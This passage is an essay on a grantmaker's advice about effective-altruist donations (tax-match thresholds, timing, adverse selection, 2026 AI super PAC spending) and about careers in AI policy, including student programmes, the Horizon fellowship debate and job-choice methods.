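For the unmatched donor, the lobbying group deserves the money only if a dollar does at least 1.74 times as much good there as at the charity. For the matched donor, it has to do at least 3.48 times as much. Levin expected that the best opportunities would often meet these thresholds, because groups that can't offer a deduction will struggle to raise money if too many donors insist on one.

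He guessed that a donor needs a multiplier of about 3.5, roughly what the matched donor has, to be unusually well placed to give to charities. He thought a lot of the individual money in effective altruism came from people whose employers, such as Google and Anthropic, offered matches at least that good. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that Google matches only $10,000 per person and that many of its employees' donations were probably unmatched.

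Google caps its match at $10,000, so the match adds little to a large gift. At Levin's tax rate, a Google employee who gives $100,000 to charity gives up about $57,500 after tax, and the charities receive $110,000. That is a multiplier of 1.9, compared with 1.74 for someone with no match. If such donors are typical, an unmatched donor in a high bracket has less reason to leave charities to others. Anthropic's more generous match gives unmatched donors more reason to do so. By one employee's account, Anthropic matched relatively early staff three to one on up to half of their equity, and later staff one to one on up to a quarter. The Google employee could also compromise by giving the matched $10,000 to charity and considering lobbying groups for the rest.

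Levin listed new charities still awaiting official approval among the groups donors neglect for tax reasons. Jason, a commenter, pointed out that if a charity applies within 27 months of its creation, approval is retroactive to its founding, and donors can claim the deduction later by amending a tax return. That helps less with employer matches or donor-advised funds (accounts that give donors the deduction when they pay in and let them choose recipients later). Levin noted that donor-advised funds also can't give to lobbying groups or campaigns, so money put into one for the tax benefit can't go to much of what he recommended.

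### Giving now or saving

Levin said in December 2024 that he was saving for a larger gift because he kept seeing very good projects that Open Philanthropy and other funders couldn't support, or couldn't support quickly enough. By March 2025 he had decided to give away 5% of his income that year and save another 5% for later.

tlevin gave several reasons to give early. Money that brings people into a field can compound, because those people go on to recruit others. Donors may become less generous as they get older, or lose their savings, possibly in a global catastrophe. Giving every year is also simpler.

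But AI changes so fast that a donor who waits will know more about what works, and the savings can grow in the meantime. Levin also thought that one gift of $150,000 probably does more good than ten averaging $15,000, since an organisation can use it to hire someone or run a programme. For deductible gifts, tax can also favour saving. US taxpayers may take a fixed standard deduction instead of listing their gifts, so someone who gives a modest amount every year may get little or no tax benefit, and would do better to give several years' worth at once.

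Dickens replied that people with a steady income will give only a small part of their lifetime donations this year, so most of their giving is already delayed. He said anyone who strongly favoured giving early might borrow to do it, though he admitted this was difficult in practice. Ian Turner added that the world is getting better, so opportunities to do good should get worse.

Levin thought the considerations were roughly balanced, and an even split is a reasonable hedge when they are. For political donations, the election calendar matters more than any of these considerations. Levin published his post on donating a month after the 2024 election, and he advised people interested in supporting candidates to save their money for a later race.

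### Why has nobody else funded it?

A project that is still looking for money may have fallen into one of Levin's gaps, or several well-informed funders may have turned it down. Small donors therefore face adverse selection, because the projects they are most likely to be offered include ones that other funders have rejected, often for reasons those funders can't make public.

Several donors told a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund that they had each paid for a project because they were sure the fund would support it and they could do so faster. In several of these cases, the fund had already rejected the project. The fund also rejected an applicant whose supposedly new line of research was, according to a scientist in a neighbouring field, a common one.

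Levin raised the problem in June 2025, after *Announcing Manival* (Nottingham, 2025) presented a tool that uses language models to score grant proposals. Austin, one of the tool's developers, answered that users could tell it to check for warning signs, such as Open Philanthropy having once funded a project and then dropped it. He thought the losses from adverse selection were tiny compared with what the field could gain by growing, and that a shortage of great projects was a bigger problem.

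Levin partly agreed. He told Nottingham's readers to worry most when the gift is large, the organisation has been around for a while or the project is risky. In those cases, he advised donors giving $100,000 or more to check with professional grantmakers, including Open Philanthropy's advisers. Paying one person for a small project usually can't do much harm, and the big funders may never have heard of it. He also tried the tool on an applicant he knew, and it took off points for missing information about the team, though the application contained that information.

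Zach Stein-Perlman's advice to a new grantmaker, *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026), supports both men's views. He calculated that moving $1 million from an ordinary project to one ten times as good creates $9 million of value, while moving it to one 1.5 times as good creates only $500,000. Finding an exceptional project is therefore worth 18 times as much as making a good decision about a borderline one, which fits Austin's view. But he also called adverse selection "extremely important". He wrote that liking a project more than your peers do is evidence that you are overrating it, and that you can often solve the problem by asking them.

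If small donors all consult Open Philanthropy before they give, however, their choices will drift towards Open Philanthropy's, and the field will lose some of the independence that makes their money valuable in Levin's larger argument. It helps to ask what the grantmaker knows about the project rather than whether to fund it. A donor should be put off by hearing that the last grant produced nothing, but not by hearing that Open Philanthropy isn't allowed to pay for the project.

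### Political money in the 2026 midterms

Levin's case for political giving rested on legal caps that stop rich donors from crowding out everyone else. The caps don't apply to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 2026 races for 68 seats in Congress.

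Two networks supplied the money. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national rulebook, started in August 2025 with around $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that Anthropic's chief executive personally gave Public First $1 million, while the company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it be spent on elections.

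The two networks spent much of their money, $21.3 million according to Sledge, supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for the House. Public First outspent its rival by nearly two to one, but Bores lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. Both networks then became more cautious, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in a competitive race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who also lost. Stan reported that most Republicans backed by either network lost.

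In the spring, a reader of Transformer compared $880,000 in gifts made directly to candidates, the kind Levin had in mind, with $25 million from super PACs, and asked whether a direct dollar could be some 20 times as effective. On those figures it would have to be about 28 times as effective to match the super PACs' influence. That may be easier than it sounds, since the super PACs seem to have achieved so little, but their failures don't show that direct gifts worked any better. A direct gift can also count against a donor who later wants a job in government, a drawback that a large donor may not notice.

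## People and careers in AI policy

Before he became a grantmaker, Levin helped recruit and train students. He directed the governance programmes of two student groups, the Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment, which looked for members mainly in advanced computer science and mathematics classes.

### The Harvard and MIT programmes

In autumn 2022 the Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment grew in about three months from some 15 students, who met weekly to read papers, into two large organisations. According to figures their organisers published that December, more than 230 people had applied for an introductory course on AI safety and about 130 had enrolled, of whom about 60 were still attending. The governance side was much smaller, with two weekly courses that began with 15 people and kept 14.

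Keeping 14 out of 15 is a far higher rate than keeping 60 out of 130, but a reader who helped run similar programmes at Stanford suspected that the governance students had mostly been interested in the subject already, and that a larger intake would behave differently. Another organiser, at the University of Southern California, asked whether a governance course was worth the effort when everyone in that group was stronger in technical subjects.

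Levin and a fellow organiser, Kuhan Jeyapragasan, also ran two retreats, which drew 85 people in all, including guests from OpenAI, Anthropic and Open Philanthropy. Several participants at each said they were much more likely to go into alignment research or a related field such as policy, though what people say at the end of a retreat is weak evidence of what they will do. By March 2023 the Harvard group had 35 members from the two universities, according to Nyandoro in *Undergraduates Ramp Up Harvard AI Safety Team*.

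*Apply to HAIST/MAIA's AI Governance Workshop in DC* describes a three-day workshop that the Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment planned near Washington for February 2023, for people considering careers in AI policy. The organisers invited students and young professionals who already knew about AI risk. They also invited Harvard and MIT students new to the subject, who would first attend three two-hour discussions. The programme covered chips, algorithms and data as things a government might control, and the chances of international agreement. Participants would also meet people working in policy and national security, and act out how governments and companies might respond to an AI crisis. The organisers paid for travel and housing.

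Levin, Jeyapragasan and two others had by then founded the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative to support both groups and run its own programmes, starting with a winter bootcamp in machine learning. Its early money came largely from Open Philanthropy, Levin's future employer, which recommended $284,629 for bootcamps and student research and later provided $550,000 for outreach to Harvard students. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* lists a further $612,470 under December 2023 for the MIT group's office and running costs. Levin had joined Open Philanthropy by then, but all three grants were part of its field-building work, which is separate from AI governance.

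### Why he changed his advice

In June 2022, while planning a career in policy himself, Levin argued in *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* (tlevin, 2022) that people can't know whether they could be very good at a job until they try it. Because careers differ enormously in how much good they do, he thought people should start with the one that would do the most good if they excelled at it, and move to the next best only when they have evidence that they don't fit. He ranked technical safety research first, partly because he thought only 100 to 200 people did it full time. He was about 70% confident that more than half of effective altruists early in their careers should try it for at least a few months.

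He thought many students skipped this step for bad reasons. They compared themselves with friends who knew the vocabulary, decided they must be better suited to policy or philosophy, and never tested the idea. He included himself, writing in a footnote that his own reasons for choosing policy (he liked it, wrote and spoke well, and was a US citizen) had not been good enough to justify skipping the test.

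A commenter with more than three years in policy work objected that applied AI policy was even shorter of people. The commenter guessed that only a few dozen people were doing it well, and doubted that becoming the 200th technical researcher was better than becoming the 25th person in policy. The commenter had also never needed to tell good safety research from bad without help, and said that asking three to five trusted experts was enough and took far less time than months of study. Levin replied that people still need some technical understanding to know which experts to trust, but he crossed out several of his claims about policy careers.

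They also disagreed about what policy is for. Levin thought that success ultimately depended on researchers finding a way to make AI safe, after which the leading companies would probably adopt it. The commenter pointed out that a government might seize the technology during an international crisis and race ahead without the safety measures. Levin conceded that he had probably relied too heavily on one scenario.

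In May 2023, a month before he started at Open Philanthropy, Levin withdrew the post's conclusion. He now thought most early-career effective altruists should try to contribute to AI governance, unless they had exceptional talent for alignment research or were a very good fit for something else. Policy work seemed more tractable to him than it had before, and alignment research seemed less so. He still favored the method of starting with the most important option and ruling it out only for good reasons.

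He had been planning to work in policy all along, although the timing might suggest that he fitted his opinion to his new job. His advice to others came to match those plans. The episode also bears on his later complaint about neglectedness. The 2022 post relied partly on how few people did technical research, and a new estimate of how much they could achieve overturned its argument.

### What counts as success for a talent programme

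In the summer of 2025 Levin defended the Horizon fellowship, whose members spend up to two years in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. The fellowship had more than 100 fellows and alumni by July 2026, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

Levin, writing as tlevin, argued that fellows' publications are a poor guide to how well Horizon, or almost any talent programme, works. He would look instead at where participants end up soon afterwards and how good they are. He called Horizon "objectively strong" on the first measure. On the second, he had spent some time forming a view and thought the fellows were good on average, but he could share little of the evidence and admitted that this was "not an especially epistemically satisfying answer". He was speaking for himself and had recommended donating to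 Horizon.

The evidence on placements is easier to check. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service. Horizon also cites placements in its own publicity. Harvard's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026), a notice for a short course that Horizon runs with a Washington think tank, lists the White House science office and the conservative Heritage Foundation among the places where last year's participants now work.

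A fellow's first placement is weak evidence of the programme's effect, because Horizon funds the fellows and a congressional office has little reason to turn down a capable person it doesn't have to pay. Fellows earn between $78,000 and $190,000 or more, according to a notice at Rutgers. The next job is better evidence, and it is the one Levin would count. But people who apply for a policy fellowship usually want a policy career already, and some would have found one without help. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would measure the effect better.

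Replying to tlevin, Michael Dickens accepted that Horizon's fellows were talented and that Horizon was good at getting them into important positions. But he worried that they might not use those positions to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). He thought their published work was more relevant to that question.

Others on the forums have argued about how many fellows share Dickens's priorities. *Horizon Institute for Public Service is not x-risk-pilled* warned that Horizon's people were not convinced of existential risk, then added that some readers had reported different experiences with a minority of them. One commenter called the mixture deliberate and both groups' goals laudable. Another said some fellows were actively making things worse. A commenter on *Samin's Shortform* suggested that donors ask how closely expertise in technology policy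 correlates with the outcomes they want. The commenter allowed that the correlation might be weak or even negative, but doubted that a programme open only to people worried about extinction could place its fellows nearly as well.

Journalists had raised almost the opposite concern. In October 2023 Politico reported on Senate fellows whose salaries were paid with Open Philanthropy's money. According to Fortune's summary of the report (2023), the three senators leading on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had such a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrain technology companies now. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought it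 improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Open Philanthropy's early support for OpenAI, which the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* also mentioned, added to the suspicion.

Horizon argues that policymakers struggle to keep up with new technology and need staff who understand it. That is a good reason to have such fellows, but it doesn't address Stretton's objection, which was about who pays them. Horizon's link to effective altruism may have become more awkward since. Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that by September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting "doom" about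 AI.

Some critics fear that Horizon's fellows will push Congress to act on catastrophic risk, while Dickens fears that they won't. Published work can't settle this, because congressional aides write memos and draft bills for the people they work for, and an aide who cared about extinction would have good reason to keep quiet about it while reporters were looking for a hidden agenda. Levin is right about that, but his preferred measure also leaves Dickens's question open, since a fellow who quietly cares about extinction can have exactly the same career as one who doesn't care. Asking former fellows and their host offices what the fellows worked on and what they changed would come closer to an answer.

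### Choosing a job

Levin suggests discussing personal fit early in career conversations. In July 2025, he described two that had made little progress for more than 20 minutes. Each became more productive once someone asked about the person's strengths and weaknesses and which kinds of work they had enjoyed. He guessed that effective altruists have usually thought hard about which job does the most good or carries the most prestige, and much less about which one suits them.

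This is a change of emphasis from 2022, when he wanted people to start with the most important job. The two views are compatible if people use past experience as evidence for considering less important jobs. Even in 2022, he rejected "I'm a people person" as a reason to avoid research, but accepted that someone who had hated a long project with little feedback had learned something useful.

His own decision in the summer of 2023 shows how he combines many considerations. He could take the Open Philanthropy job, go to law school or finish his master's degree. He made a spreadsheet with a column for each option and a row for every argument he heard, and scored how strongly each argument supported each option. He gave two of the rows as examples:

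| Argument | Open Philanthropy job | Law school | Master's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study delays full-time work, where most of the impact will come | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Legal knowledge is useful in policy work | 0 | 5 | 0 |

On these two rows the job gets 10 points, law school 5 and the master's 3. Levin wrote that he wouldn't take the sum as a final answer. He used the spreadsheet to keep every argument in view, because he had noticed that the last few he heard always seemed the most important. It also kept him from counting an argument again when a second person made it, although a persuasive person might move a score from 4 to 5. And it made him less likely to let one seemingly decisive argument settle the decision.

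The total is unreliable because it depends on how he divided the arguments into rows. If he had split the legal argument into two rows, one about reading laws and one about drafting them, and scored each at 5, law school would have tied with the job even though he had learned nothing new.

The score of 10 for avoiding delay matters most here. A year earlier, in a 2022 post, Levin guessed that each year of delay reduces the lifetime impact of a person in policy by 10% to 20%. He assumed that powerful AI was about 20 years away and that the person would be promoted four times before then, tripling their impact each time. Benjamin Todd replied that 20 years was only a middle guess, and that people would be at their most productive if AI came later. Todd modeled a 5% chance of powerful AI arriving each year and got a loss of 6.6%. Levin objected that the chance was probably lower in the first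 decade, and when Todd adjusted for this, the loss rose to about 8%.

If these losses compound, three years of law school would reduce a person's lifetime impact by about 19% at Todd's first figure of 6.6% a year, and by 27% to 49% on Levin's range. To break even, the degree would have to make the rest of the career about 23% more productive on Todd's figure, or 37% to 95% more on Levin's. It therefore seems reasonable to give starting work twice as many points as legal knowledge, though someone who needed a law degree for a particular job could fairly score it much higher.

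Levin had noticed people ruling out valuable jobs because of the pay, though those with high salaries could have saved enough to take them. In June 2025 he suggested that people work out how much they spend, choose a likely scenario, such as three years in a public-sector job at half their current pay, and save enough to cover it on top of an emergency fund.

Someone who spends $90,000 a year and would bring home $60,000 in a government job would need $90,000 to cover the gap for three years. An emergency fund of six months' spending adds $45,000, for a savings target of $135,000. If they can live on $80,000 instead, the target falls to $100,000 and they reach it sooner. Levin thought a definite number would help people worry less about money and give more of it away.

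One commenter doubted that savings worth six months' spending could make people feel secure if they expect AI to upend the economy. That might be far too little if many office jobs disappear, and someone who fears an authoritarian government may want enough to move abroad. Another commenter answered that many of these scenarios involve rapid growth and soaring share prices, which would make savings worth more. That helps people who own shares, if they keep their jobs until prices rise.

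**Political donations.** Levin agreed with a warning on the forum that giving to a candidate can make it harder to work in government when the other party is in power. Even a small gift from several elections ago can cause trouble. He thought donating would do little further harm to people who had already given to the same party, though larger and more recent gifts hurt somewhat more.

He made another exception for people who couldn't see themselves joining an administration of the other party anyway. They might have left a permanent public record of criticising it, have something in their past that rules out a government job, or find the idea unbearable. He asked people in the last group to consider whether they really couldn't stand a few years of it for an exceptional opportunity. He also cautioned that people who feel sure they will never want a government job may change their minds.

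This limits his argument that small donors should support candidates because the law caps what rich donors can give. The people who know the most about AI policy, and could choose candidates best, often have the most to lose from donating. An engineer who doesn't want to work in Washington is better placed to donate, perhaps on the advice of a policy expert who can't.

### The people the funder wants

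Levin told applicants in 2023 that Open Philanthropy's hires would be hard to replace. He reasons the same way about other professions. When someone on the forum argued that paying for two public defenders was clearly better than being one, Levin answered that a very talented lawyer might do more good than the two or three the money would pay for. The reply was that lawyers and doctors who see one client at a time vary less in how much they accomplish than software engineers do, because they can only take on so many cases. Grantmaking is closer to engineering in this respect, because one good decision can direct millions of dollars.

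In 2025 Open Philanthropy advertised for senior generalists to work across its teams on global catastrophic risks, and for grantmakers in technical AI safety. The AI governance team was also hiring. One of its grantmakers wrote that the work suited people who could form their own opinions, act on them and tolerate not knowing for years whether a grant did any good, but was a poor fit for anyone who wanted to spend nearly all their time on research. The grantmaker also thought people were too quick to assume that Open Philanthropy could find someone just as good if they didn't apply.

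In 2026, Coefficient Giving sought people with similar independence to work on US AI policy, where they would shape strategy as well as choose grants. Levin's questions about strengths and past enjoyment are a sensible way to prepare for these jobs, which depend more on judgement than on a particular degree. Some people should conclude from their answers that the jobs wouldn't suit them. For example, someone who left research because they hated waiting years for feedback would find the same problem in grantmaking.

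Applicants can also underrate themselves. In a discussion about who should run a grantmaking fund, tlevin said he would be sad if people ruled themselves out because they scored low on conscientiousness in a personality test. The score depends heavily on whom you compare yourself with, and people surrounded by very organised classmates may score themselves too harshly. The other person replied that their own lateness and disorganisation probably did make them worse at running the fund.
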